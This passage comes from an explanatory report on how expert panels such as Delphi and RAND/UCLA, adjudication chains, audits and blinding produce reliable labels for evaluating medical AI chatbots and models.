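The project first has to choose the physicians. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend using five to 20 experts with differing knowledge. They cite two experiments that found no clear differences in performance among panels ranging from three to 11 people. The mix of members probably matters more than size. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, report that when mixed panels rate a medical procedure, the doctors who perform it give it the highest ratings and primary care doctors give it the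 lowest. Similarly, a panel without emergency physicians might accept the criterion about precautionary visits with little argument.

The physicians then answer the first questionnaire alone. In the classical version, it is open-ended, and the organisers build the later questions from the issues the experts raise. Most projects now start with a fixed list, which is quicker but limits the panel to what the organisers thought of. The organisers may also send everyone a summary of the research.

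Wording can change the result at this stage. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% did when the question mentioned letting radicals hold meetings. Physicians will likewise readily agree on a criterion such as "The reply is suitably cautious" because each can read a different threshold into it, but they will disagree again when they grade real replies.

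Next, the organisers send each physician a summary, usually the median and the quartiles, which bound the middle half of the answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone outside the middle half may either defend their answer or reconsider it. The minority therefore has to do the arguing, while people near the median can keep their answers without giving a reason. Rowe and Wright suggest asking everyone to explain their answers, because two experts may choose the same number for quite different reasons.

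The physicians read the summary and answer again, and the cycle repeats. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) lists three points at which a panel can stop: when its answers are stable, when it reaches consensus, or after a set number of rounds. Rowe and Wright think three rounds of fixed questions are generally enough. In one experiment they cite, the quality of the estimates rose until the fourth round. In another, accuracy peaked at the third round and then fell.

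### Why the threshold comes first

A project that ends its Delphi rounds at consensus has to define how much agreement counts as consensus. Suppose 12 physicians vote on five proposed criteria for a rubric, which receive 11, 10, 9, 8 and 7 votes. A threshold of 80% admits two of the criteria, 75% admits three and two thirds admits four. If the organisers choose the threshold after seeing these votes, they are deciding which criteria enter the rubric, but they can still truthfully report that every criterion in it reached consensus.

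The people running the study should also decide in advance what happens to a criterion that misses the threshold. Otherwise they may be tempted to run another round for the criteria they like and drop the others.

Answers are *stable* when they have stopped changing between rounds and *agreed* when they are close together. If six physicians rate the emergency-department criterion at 7 or higher in both the second and third rounds, and the other three rate it at 1 or 2 both times, the panel is stable but divided. Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to hold more rounds to try to force a consensus when experts have fundamental reasons for disagreeing. The panel's result is that physicians disagree about this criterion.

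A panel can also agree before its ratings are stable. All nine members might give ratings of 7 or higher in the second round, and then two might drop to 3 after reading a new objection, which the organisers would miss if they stopped at the second round. They need to compare each person's ratings between rounds, because the median can stay the same when individual ratings change. For example, it stays the same if two physicians go from 3 to 8 while two others go from 8 to 3, even though four of the nine have changed their ratings.

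### A meeting between two private ratings

The *RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method* adds a discussion to Delphi. Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it in the 1980s to measure how often doctors operated on patients who did not need it and failed to operate on patients who did. Trials seldom cover every kind of patient a doctor sees, so a panel of experts uses the available evidence to judge the remaining cases.

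The panel rates detailed types of patient, known as indications. In a study of heart procedures, one indication was a patient with severe angina despite the best drug treatment, disease in two arteries, moderately reduced heart function, a very positive stress test and a low to moderate surgical risk. A rating of 1 means the expected harms of the procedure greatly outweigh the benefits, and 9 means the reverse. A 5 can mean that harms and benefits are about equal, or that the expert cannot judge.

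The experts first rate every indication at home, with a review of the research for reference. They then meet for a day or two under a trained moderator. Each expert has a personal sheet showing the spread of the panel's first ratings, with their own marked. They discuss the indications they disagreed on, then individually rate every indication again.

Fitch and colleagues stress that nobody should push the panel towards consensus. The second rating is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from disagreement caused by tiredness or misunderstanding. They advise moderators to ask a neutral question about how to treat the kind of patient in question, and never to ask an outlier directly why they differ from everyone else. Sometimes the outlier realises that the rating was a mistake, and sometimes they stand by it, which the procedure accepts as legitimate dissent.

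The panel may also rewrite the list of indications. If "mild angina" covers two grades of the condition and the experts pictured different ones, the moderator can split the indication and have them rate each grade. The nine physicians might similarly find that some had imagined a two-month-old baby and others an eight-year-old child.

Members give up their anonymity during the meeting, which Delphi's inventors had wanted to avoid. Fitch and colleagues believe that good moderation largely controls the resulting bias. The private second rating is another safeguard, because members don't have to announce whether they changed their minds.

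### Nine ratings with a median of 8

After the second round, the method classifies each indication by its median rating. A median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure "appropriate", 4 to 6 makes it "uncertain" and 1 to 3 makes it "inappropriate". But an indication with *disagreement* is "uncertain" whatever its median. For a panel of nine, disagreement usually means that at least three ratings are between 1 and 3 and at least three are between 7 and 9.

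The table applies the rule to invented ratings of the emergency-department criterion, with "accepted" in place of "appropriate".

| Ratings | Median | Ratings of 1–3 | Ratings of 7–9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | 3 | 6 | Uncertain |
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | 2 | 6 | Accepted |
| 1, 2, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | 2 | 7 | Accepted |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Uncertain |

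In the first row, the median of 8 suggests strong support, and a majority vote would accept the criterion six to three. Neither the median nor the vote would show that a third of the panel considers the criterion plainly wrong. Under the disagreement rule, the three physicians can keep the majority from settling the matter without having to persuade anyone.

A single changed rating can remove the protection. In the second row, one dissenter has moved from 2 to 4, perhaps out of politeness, and the criterion passes. The third row even meets the method's definition of *agreement*, which allows up to two ratings outside the third of the scale that contains the median, however strongly those two experts object.

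"Uncertain" also covers two different situations. The physicians in the last row all think the matter is evenly balanced or cannot judge it, while those in the first row are mostly sure of their answers but contradict one another. A project should store the ratings along with the label to preserve this difference.

Organisers need to define disagreement beforehand. One early definition dropped the highest and lowest of nine ratings and counted the panel as disagreeing if the other seven included both a 1 and a 9. By that definition, the panel in the first row does not disagree. Under the usual definition, the share of low ratings needed varies with panel size. Panels of eight and ten both need three low ratings, which is 38% of the smaller panel but 30% of the larger.

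Researchers in Madrid developed a measure that works for any number of experts. It takes the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and compares it with a limit:

limit = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of the midpoint between those percentiles from 5)

In the first row of the table, the percentiles are 4 and 8, so they are 4 points apart and their midpoint is 6. The limit is 2.35 + 1.5 × 1, or 3.85. The 4-point gap is above this limit, so the panel disagrees, as it does under the usual rule. Fitch and colleagues report very few conflicts between the two rules in tests on more than 16,400 indications.

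Protecting the minority makes the labels less reproducible. Suppose a third of all physicians would rate the criterion between 1 and 3, and the rest between 7 and 9. The table shows what randomly chosen panels of nine would decide.

| Rule | Accept | Uncertain | Reject | Chance that two panels match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86% | – | 14% | 75% |
| Disagreement rule | 38% | 61% | 1% | 52% |

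The rule nearly eliminates rejections of a criterion that most physicians support, and it reveals the split in 61% of cases. But 38% of panels happen to include fewer than three dissenters and accept the criterion as if nobody seriously objected.

### Delphi against averages and ordinary meetings

Gene Rowe and George Wright's *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with a simple average of separate answers and with groups that met and talked without a set procedure.

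| Delphi compared with | Studies in which Delphi did better | Ties | Studies in which Delphi did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of separate answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Unstructured groups | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The first row is weaker evidence for Delphi than it looks. Rowe and Wright's 2001 chapter reports that only five of the 12 favourable studies found significant gains in accuracy, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. In another five, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that could have been chance. The remaining two found an advantage only under some conditions. In one of these, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields, but less accurate on other questions.

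Counting studies also leaves out the size of each effect. Many participants were students who answered general-knowledge questions or made forecasts, so the results apply only indirectly to medical panels. Delphi seems a reasonable choice over an unmanaged meeting and probably improves a little on a plain average, but the review found no consistent evidence that it beats other structured procedures.

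The nominal group technique, like the RAND/UCLA method, lets experts talk between private estimates. Rowe and Wright cite six comparisons of this technique with Delphi, of which two favoured the nominal group technique, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference. A project can therefore choose between a meeting and a questionnaire largely on cost, unless its experts need to look at something together, as the sleep technologists did.

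### Reasons work better than numbers

Delphi's effect on accuracy seems to depend on what the summary shown between rounds contains. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, people made forecasts over several rounds. Between rounds, one group saw nothing, one saw the means and medians of the group's forecasts, and one saw other members' reasons without any averages.

The group that saw reasons improved most. Its members changed their forecasts less than people who saw only averages or nothing, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. The other two groups' changes did not tend to make them more accurate. Since even people who saw nothing changed their forecasts, some of the movement in any Delphi comes from simply being asked again.

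Other studies fit this pattern. In two experiments that compared Delphi panels with people who answered repeatedly without feedback, the feedback either didn't help or did harm. Feedback in such studies has usually been only a mean or median. One of the two experiments did include written arguments, but Rowe and Wright suspect that no kind of feedback would have helped with its task and participants. In a third study, averages with reasons led to more accurate judgements than averages alone.

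If the organisers send back only a median, the three physicians who object to precautionary visits learn only that they are outnumbered, and the other six get no reason to reconsider. Either group could change its mind after reading a sentence about how crowded emergency departments affect sicker children. If the organisers want to send numbers too, they could wait until everyone has read the reasons and answered once more.

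### Three panels, the same operations

A panel can reach a firm result that another panel would not. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested whether this happens with the RAND/UCLA method. They randomly selected experts nominated by specialist societies to form three panels of nine on heart operations and three more on hysterectomy. Panels on the same subject rated the same cases without contact with each other.

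| What the panels judged | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a heart operation was inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Whether a heart operation was necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Whether a hysterectomy was inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 |

The hysterectomy panels look much less consistent than the heart panels, but the two kappas for inappropriate use are nearly the same, so beyond chance the panels were about equally consistent on both subjects. The kappas imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 90% on the heart cases and a little over half on hysterectomy, presumably because the heart panels seldom called an operation inappropriate. Fitch and colleagues attribute the lower consistency on hysterectomy to weaker research, which gave the experts less to build on, and that may be part of the reason.

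Panels that agree with a kappa of about 0.5 can still differ greatly in practice. When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, which suggests that the share was about twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. The share classed as necessary varied by 20%. They concluded that the criteria can help to compare groups of patients but should not by themselves direct the care of an individual. Similarly, in AI evaluation, a rubric from one panel may rank two models correctly and still be a poor guide to whether a particular reply is wrong.

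Later trials have also tested some panel ratings. In 1984, a panel rated an operation that clears the main artery in the neck, when only one randomised trial of it existed. Six more trials appeared over the next 14 years. Fitch and colleagues report that these confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 indications and refuted none. The 44 covered about 30% of the operations surgeons performed, so most of the panel's practical advice remained untested. Still, few other procedures for combining judgements have been tested against evidence that appeared only after the judgements were made.

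### Sackman's objections

In 1974, Harold Sackman, a RAND researcher, published an attack on Delphi that became the book *Delphi Critique*. He argued that organisers picked their experts unsystematically, so nobody could repeat a study, and that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's. He also called the resulting consensus "manipulated group suggestion".

The last charge is the most serious for anyone who wants labels. Delphi hides names, but each expert can still see where the majority stands, and people conform to anonymous majorities too. The 1996 experiment gives Sackman some support, since seeing averages changed people's answers without making them more accurate. Defenders can reply that this is an objection to sending bare averages and to stopping only at consensus, neither of which Delphi requires. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude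 that changes of opinion are most likely to be sound when a group's members differ and the procedure protects minority views. The RAND/UCLA rule is one way to protect them. Organisers can also check for conformity with the tests in the previous section.

Choosing panelists at random from nominated experts, as Shekelle and colleagues did, largely addresses the complaint that panels are chosen unsystematically. The claim that experts do no better than laypeople is harder to settle. Rowe and Wright believe that experiments on students may underestimate how well Delphi works, because people who know little have no good reason to resist a wrong average. But there is little direct evidence for this, and most of it comes from the study of computing staff and naval personnel.

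### When the dissenters leave

Answering the same questions repeatedly is tedious, and Rowe and Wright note that panel members tend to drop out after each round. They treat the effect on accuracy as an open question, because the people who leave might be the least able or just the busiest. For labels, it matters more whether the people who leave disagree with the rest of the panel.

Suppose 12 physicians vote on the emergency-department criterion and the project requires 75% support. In the first round, eight are in favour and four are against, so support is 67%. The four learn from the summary that they are in the minority, and two of them don't return the next questionnaire. Nobody changes their answer, yet support is now eight out of ten, or 80%, and the project reports a consensus.

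The simplest check is to carry forward the last answer of everyone who left. Here that gives 67% again, so the apparent consensus came entirely from physicians dropping out. The project should also report how many people answered each round, and compare the first answers of those who stayed with those of the people who left. If the two groups began with similar views, drop-out is less of a concern. Asking people why they left would also help, because losing physicians who felt ignored may bias the result more than losing those who were busy.

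Adding rounds makes this problem worse, because in each extra round the remaining members can learn from one another and discouraged members of the minority can drop out.

### Live summaries and averages without consensus

*Real-time Delphi* replaces separate rounds with a website that updates the summary whenever someone answers. Members can return and revise at any time, which can save weeks of waiting for questionnaires. But the first few answers may have too much influence, because all later members see them. A project can avoid this by hiding the summary from each member until they have submitted an answer, and by storing that first answer separately.

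The *IDEA protocol* is named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts research a question and each give a private estimate. They then see the others' estimates, discuss the reasons for the differences and privately estimate again. The organisers average the second estimates. The experts don't have to agree, so discussion can end once they understand one another's evidence.

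Averaging the experts' answers suits questions with a numerical answer, such as the proportion of parents who would misread a dosing instruction. It works less well for the emergency-department criterion. If six physicians answer 8 and three answer 2, the average is 6, which indicates a mild approval that none of them expressed.

### Criteria for a rubric, labels for thousands of items

Since the 1980s, medicine has used Delphi more than any other field. Khodyakov and colleagues report that it is used to develop clinical guidelines and quality-of-care measures, and to choose outcomes for trials. In each case, the panel settles a limited number of general questions whose answers other people will apply many times, as it would when writing a rubric for chatbot replies.

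Labelling every reply in Delphi rounds takes much more expert time than rating the criteria of a rubric. The table compares a rubric of 40 criteria with the 1,741 sections of chatbot replies from Cecil and Freedman's study. The figures are based on nine physicians and two rounds, with one minute per criterion rating and 30 seconds per section rating.

| | 40 criteria | 1,741 sections |
|---|---|---|
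| Ratings by the whole panel | 720 | 31,338 |
| Time per physician | 1 hour 20 minutes | 29 hours |

These times exclude reading the summary, writing reasons and any meeting, and half a minute is not long to check a medical claim. Fitch and colleagues say that panels find it difficult to manage more than about 2,000 indications, even though each takes only a line or two to describe. Applying the same procedure to the 1.67 million photographs in Krause and colleagues' training set would require about 30 million ratings.

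The effort also has diminishing returns, because experts who rate a very long list start to contradict themselves. A Spanish panel on heart procedures rated about 2,000 indications, and the organisers found 90 possible inconsistencies. An inconsistency would be, for example, approving an operation for a patient with a reassuring test result but not for an otherwise identical patient with a worrying one. Most were borderline cases where one or two experts' ratings had tipped the result. The organisers had to call the panel back to settle them.

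The RAND/UCLA method is a compromise in which panels rate types of patient rather than individual patients. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels*, the panels rated 2,894 scenarios, and the researchers then matched 1,020 patients' records to them. A chatbot project could have its panel rate types of flaw, such as "delays a call to the doctor by one day, for a child over two with no warning signs". A single trained reader could then match each section of a reply to a type and give that section the panel's label for the type.

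This works only if the types cover nearly everything the readers will meet, do not overlap, and are specific enough that the panel would judge every example of a type alike. Readers will also match some sections to the wrong type. The clinical reviewers in *When Rubrics Fail* found that people can agree on a criterion and still disagree on how to apply it. A project therefore needs to test a Delphi rubric on real replies, with readers who did not help write it, even when the panel has reached a high level of consensus.

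The project must also decide how to treat criteria that remain "uncertain". Leaving them out makes the rubric easier to defend, but a model could then do well while handling the most contested questions badly. Counting them as settled hides the panel's objection. The project could instead mark these criteria as contested and calculate each model's score twice, once with the majority's answer and once with the minority's. If a model's rank changes, people choosing between models will know that their choice depends on a point physicians disagree about.

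## Procedures that chain several methods

Most large labelling projects give some items more expert time than others. If three specialists label an easy item separately and agree, a discussion will probably take up their time and change nothing, so the project can save that time for the items on which they split. Some of those will stay disputed after a second look, and the project needs a final rule for them, such as a vote, a ruling or removal from the data. *ProMedical* (2026), for example, reports that physicians compared pairs of medical answers and that a third, senior physician ruled when the first two disagreed. The RAND/UCLA method also chains several steps: private ratings, a meeting and a rule for whatever stays unsettled.

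### One photograph through three steps

Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, used a three-step chain to label 6,904 photographs of the retina from a hospital in Seoul. The labels covered diabetic retinopathy, retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein) and age-related macular degeneration (AMD), which damages the centre of the retina.

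A photograph might show a few faint yellow deposits near the centre, an early sign of AMD. Three retina specialists label it separately, and only one marks AMD. Each specialist then sees the others' assessments and looks again. If the other two notice the deposits and change their labels, the photograph counts as positive. If the three still disagree, a senior ophthalmologist decides. If the senior ophthalmologist finds the photograph too borderline to call, the researchers exclude it from the analysis for that disease. They excluded 131 photographs for AMD, 47 for diabetic retinopathy and 23 for vein occlusion.

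The table shows what the later steps changed among the photographs that kept a label. The split rates and the last column were calculated from the published percentages.

| Disease | Kappa among the three specialists | Photographs with a split | Final positives | Final positives that a majority of first labels missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 0.66 | about 11% | 949 | 147 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.90 | about 2% | 538 | 14 |
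| Vein occlusion | 0.97 | under 1% | 329 | 6 |

The chain made little difference for the two diseases on which the specialists already agreed. For AMD, it changed 147 labels from negative under majority vote to positive. Only split photographs reached the second step, so in each of these cases the final label matched the one specialist who had seen AMD rather than the two who had not. A lone specialist had marked AMD on roughly 430 photographs, so about a third of them ended up positive. Hardly any photograph with two positive votes ended up negative.

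Overlooked deposits would explain this pattern, as missed microaneurysms did in Krause and colleagues' study. But the specialists also seem to have used different thresholds, since one marked AMD on 17.4% of photographs and another on 7.8%. Labels from the later steps may partly reflect the lower threshold. The article's main text does not separate cases where the two colleagues changed their minds in the second step from cases where the senior overruled them in the third.

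The senior could not decide 131 photographs, about one in seven of the AMD splits. Removing them makes the test easier, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slightly inflated the measured specificity.

### Three tests of language models

Tests of language models need another stage, in which someone scores each model's answers. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on the records of 300 patients at a public hospital in Johannesburg. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the Chinese company Alibaba with 2,500 medical cases. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has 5,000 health conversations.

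The table uses macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for "criterion met" and one for "not met".

| | Inpatient study | ClinConsensus | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts per item | Two specialists, who then meet | Two separate groups, with 90 and 45 physicians in total | Usually two physicians |
| Agreement | Rank correlation of 0.40 between two panels' diagnosis scores | Macro-F1 of 0.71–0.84 between groups, depending on the model graded | Macro-F1 of 0.57–0.73 between physicians, depending on the theme |
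| Sent to senior experts | 20 of 300 cases | No split gradings | No split gradings |
| Scores the models | Three language models, adjusted to match panels | Mainly GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 |

In the inpatient study, two specialists reviewed each record separately, then met and agreed on a diagnosis. After agreeing, they saw the ward's diagnosis and scored one randomly chosen model's diagnosis from 1 to 5. This order kept the models from influencing the reference diagnosis. Panels could not score every diagnosis, because ten models and 300 cases produce about 3,000 diagnoses, and a panel cost about $40 per case. A jury of three language models therefore compared each diagnosis with the panel's.

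The jury was about one point stricter than the panels. Bassett and colleagues corrected this by using 330 panel scores to fit a curve that converts each jury score into the score a panel would probably give. The curve never reverses the order of two jury scores. The correction pushed most scores towards the top of the scale, which roughly halved the gap between the best and worst models' average scores, from 0.48 to 0.25 points. Someone who sees only the corrected scores could therefore underestimate how much the models differ.

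A second panel re-scored 30 of the diagnoses. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the first panels' scores, compared with 0.68 for the jury's. This is weak evidence that the jury is the better scorer, because the sample is small and the second panel did not see the patients' records.

ClinConsensus keeps the judgements of its two physician groups separate. Each group judged 2,750 model answers, checking each answer against the 30 yes-or-no criteria for its case, which made 82,500 decisions per group. An automated grader then gets one agreement score for each group. GPT-5.1 scored 0.779 against the first group, mostly residents, and 0.738 against the second, mostly fully trained attending physicians, a difference that a merged label would have hidden.

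The groups often disagreed about answers that gave sound general advice but left details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Zheng and colleagues describe these as disagreements about whether implicit advice satisfies a specific criterion, so a stricter written rule might settle many of them. GPT-5.1 was stricter than either group, marking 36.9% of criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two physician groups.

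The pass mark also comes from physicians, who wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases. A separate group graded these answers, which met about 10 of the 30 criteria on average, so a model gets no credit on a case until it meets 10. The researchers say this mark represents what physicians typically write down, not a line between safe and unsafe answers.

In HealthBench, physicians reach agreement earlier, when choosing the criteria. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that 34 criteria are backed by a consensus of physicians, and that at least one of them applies to 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations. Physicians also wrote criteria for individual conversations. Even after agreeing that a criterion mattered, physicians did not always apply it the same way, and they split on 22.5% of gradings overall and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals.

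Borgohain and Mariathas point out that 94.1% of the graded cases had exactly two physicians, so most splits are ties. Adding a third physician for every split would have required about 6,600 more judgements, an 11% increase on the 60,896 collected for HealthBench. That would be a small addition for a majority label, but HealthBench uses these grades to check its automated grader, and ties are informative for that purpose too. The macro-F1 figures for HealthBench and ClinConsensus are not directly comparable, because HealthBench's physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and such an imbalance tends to lower macro-F1 even when raw agreement is the same.

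One disputed grading can change a HealthBench score a great deal. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a reply's score is its total divided by the sum of the positive points, with negative results counted as zero. Ravichandran and colleagues give the example of a reply about a patient with haemophilia whose bleeding would not stop. The reply earned 7 points for mentioning fluids, but it didn't tell the user to call for emergency help, so it lost 10 points and didn't earn the 10 available for giving that advice. Its total was −3, so it scored zero. If a grader had decided that the reply did tell the user to call for help promptly, it would have scored 17 out of a possible 25, or 68%.

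### What 1,000 items cost

Suppose three experts each label 1,000 items "yes" or "no" and disagree on 250 of them. The table compares ways to proceed from there and includes two procedures that start differently. For the row with a second look, we assume that 100 items are still disputed afterwards.

| Procedure | First judgements | Later judgements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, with a third for their splits | 2,000 | about 167 | 2,167 |
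| Three experts, majority vote | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Three experts, senior ruling on splits | 3,000 | 250 | 3,250 |
| Three experts, two more votes on splits | 3,000 | 500 | 3,500 |
| Three experts, second look, then senior ruling | 3,000 | 850 | 3,850 |
| Three experts, up to two rounds of discussion | 3,000 | up to 1,500 | up to 4,500 |
| Five experts on every item | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

Arbitration by a blind arbiter (first row) gives the same labels as the majority vote (second row). When Baek and colleagues reconstructed this procedure from their specialists' first labels, it took between 2.00 and 2.10 readings per photograph instead of three. When three experts agree, two more votes can't change the majority, so adding two experts only on the 250 splits gives the same labels as having five experts judge everything, with 1,500 fewer judgements.

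These totals treat all judgements as equally expensive, which they rarely are. If a disputed item takes twice as long to judge as an average one and the senior expert's time costs three times as much, the 250 rulings cost as much as 1,500 first judgements. Two full rounds of discussion would cost as much as the whole first stage, because the disputed items take twice as long there too.

A project that needs only a majority label has little reason to pay for five experts on every item. A larger first panel is better when experts overlook most errors, because items that everyone passes never reach later stages. At the 21% catch rate in Cecil and Freedman's study, five independent readers would together flag about 69% of the errors, compared with 51% for three, but this would require 2,000 more judgements. The project would still need an arbiter for the additional splits, because a majority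 vote would reject most of these catches.

More first judgements also help when the aim is to learn how opinion divides. A two-to-one split can easily occur whether a tenth of physicians in the profession would object or half would. Discussion would make the estimate worse, because the votes would no longer be independent. But if most splits come from slips or an unclear guideline, the money is better spent on a second look with reasons attached.

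Preparing the cases can take far more time than labelling them. Zheng and colleagues report that physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case and its criteria, depending on difficulty. That comes to nearly 30,000 hours for the whole set, not counting another two to four hours of review per case.

### Audits, second panels and logs

The later stages rely on the first to pick out the items that need attention. A *random audit* checks this by sending a random sample of the agreed items to another expert. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a chain in which a language model adjudicates annotations of clinical-trial documents. Human experts review the model's low-confidence rulings and a random sample of its rulings, which can reveal errors made with high confidence.

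In the example with 1,000 items, an auditor might check 75 of the 750 agreed labels. If six are wrong, about 60 of the 750 probably are, though the true number could plausibly be from 30 to 120. Even if the auditor finds no errors, up to 30 of the 750 could still be wrong. The project should mix the 75 items with disputed ones so that the auditor cannot tell which labels were unanimous.

The share of work audited can also depend on its quality. The largest of ClinConsensus's three teams checked between 10% and 30% of each physician's cases, depending on how good the earlier ones had been. Senior clinicians later audited a random sample of about 20% of the cases that remained in the test.

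An auditor with the same training as the panel may miss the same errors, so some audits should use written sources. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines. This newer test has 525 queries from clinicians, with criteria written by physicians for each case (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Of the 985 criteria with clinical content, 28 contradicted the relevant guideline and another 67 had no support in it. A language model did the matching, and the researchers allow for an error rate of up to 3%, or about 30 criteria, so the 28 are best treated as a list for physicians to check.

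Having a *second panel* judge a sample of items can detect labels that depend on who judged them, but only if that panel repeats the whole chain. In the inpatient study, the second panel started from the first panel's diagnosis and re-scored a model against it, so it could detect differences in scoring between panels but not a wrong diagnosis by the first panel.

A *log* of first answers, later changes and reasons shows where in the chain a label came from. Because Baek and colleagues saved the first labels, it is possible to work out that 147 AMD positives had started with a single specialist. They recommend recording each reader's label before and after the reader sees anyone else's, so that a project can monitor which way readers change their labels and whether they become more accurate. If colleagues nearly always change their labels to match one specialist's, the project should find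 out why.

Eleven physicians reviewed the 100 tasks in *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on health records. The log stores the text before and after every edit and the reason for it, so reviewers can reject one edit without losing the rest. Published labels also need version numbers. Ye and colleagues, whose audit questioned many of the original MedCalc-Bench labels, suspect that Anthropic used those labels when it reported results on the benchmark.

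Late review sometimes uncovers a mistake in the test itself. While analysing the 20 cases that went to senior panels, Bassett and colleagues found that the models had received images of the radiology reports at 128 by 128 pixels, too small for a person to read. They reran every case with larger images. The average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 2.90 to 3.28, and most other models improved too.

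### When the panel sees the model's answer

Experts who see a model's label before choosing their own may accept one they would not have proposed themselves. If the project then tests the same model on those labels, some of its errors will count as correct answers.

In a hypothetical test, two models each label 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no items correctly and make their errors independently. The panel setting the reference labels sees the first model's labels, corrects 60 of its 100 errors, accepts the other 40 as plausible and changes no correct labels. The first model then scores 94%, because the 40 errors the panel accepted now count as correct. The second model is equally accurate but scores about 87%, because it labels most of those 40 items correctly and is marked wrong on them.

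The panel in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) was open to this bias. A language model extracted findings from radiologists' original reports, and three other radiologists reviewed each X-ray with those findings on the screen. They could agree with all of them, agree mostly or disagree, and were told to choose "agree mostly" if the labels were plausible, even for a subtle or ambiguous finding. None of them saw the others' answers, but all three saw the same suggestions, so their votes are not fully independent. The suggestions came from a human report, which makes them more trustworthy than a model's own reading of the image. Still, a radiologist who would otherwise have marked a faint spot as normal had a reason to accept the label "nodule".

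*Blinding* prevents this bias by hiding the model's output until the expert has recorded a label. When experts are rating the output itself, the project can instead hide which system produced it. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated health summaries in random order without knowing how the researchers had produced each version. The physicians still disagreed on some questions, with an ICC of 0.653 on whether a summary was relevant but −0.088 on whether its reasoning was justified.

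To measure the bias, a project can show experts the model's labels on a random half of the items and hide them on the other half. If the experts match the model on 95% of the first half and 88% of the second, seeing the labels probably influenced them. Some of the extra matches may come from experts correcting their own slips after seeing the model's labels, so the project also needs some items with known answers.

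In the inpatient study, senior panels re-diagnosed the 20 cases on which the models and the first panels disagreed most. They could see the diagnoses from both the first panel and the models. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the first panels when measured against the senior panels' diagnoses, though the advantage was statistically clear for only two. Bassett and colleagues take this as evidence that the models outperformed the experts on these cases.

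That may be right, but the design favoured the models in two ways. The senior panels could read the models' diagnoses before deciding, and may have been persuaded by them. The researchers also chose the cases on which the models had scored worst, so a new diagnosis could hardly lower the models' scores, but it could only lower those of the first panels, whose diagnoses had been correct by definition. Cases on which the models and the first panel made the same mistake never reached the senior panels. A fairer check would add randomly chosen cases and have the senior panels record their own diagnosis before seeing any other.

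Using models to filter cases can also bias a test against those models. Before its final audit, ClinConsensus dropped every case on which answers from DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had together met more than half of the criteria. The remaining cases are harder, but for those three models in particular. Later models from the same companies may share their weaknesses and do worse on these cases than an equally good model from elsewhere. GPT-5.2 still came first, so the filter did not decide the top place, though it may have affected the ranking below it.

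## Keeping expert disagreement in the labels

If one psychiatrist rates a chatbot's reply 5 out of 5 and another rates it 1, the average is 3, the same as if both had rated it 3. Neither psychiatrist thinks the reply is mediocre, but anyone who sees only the average can't tell that they disagreed. A majority vote at least produces a label that some expert chose, but it discards the minority's answers.

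### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, looked for this problem in chatbots that people consult about their mental health. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, on subjects from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and had four language models answer each one. Three psychiatrists then separately rated all 360 replies on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), which produced 1,080 sets of ratings.

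The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The table shows five of the factors, with each psychiatrist's average rating.

| Factor | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
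| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
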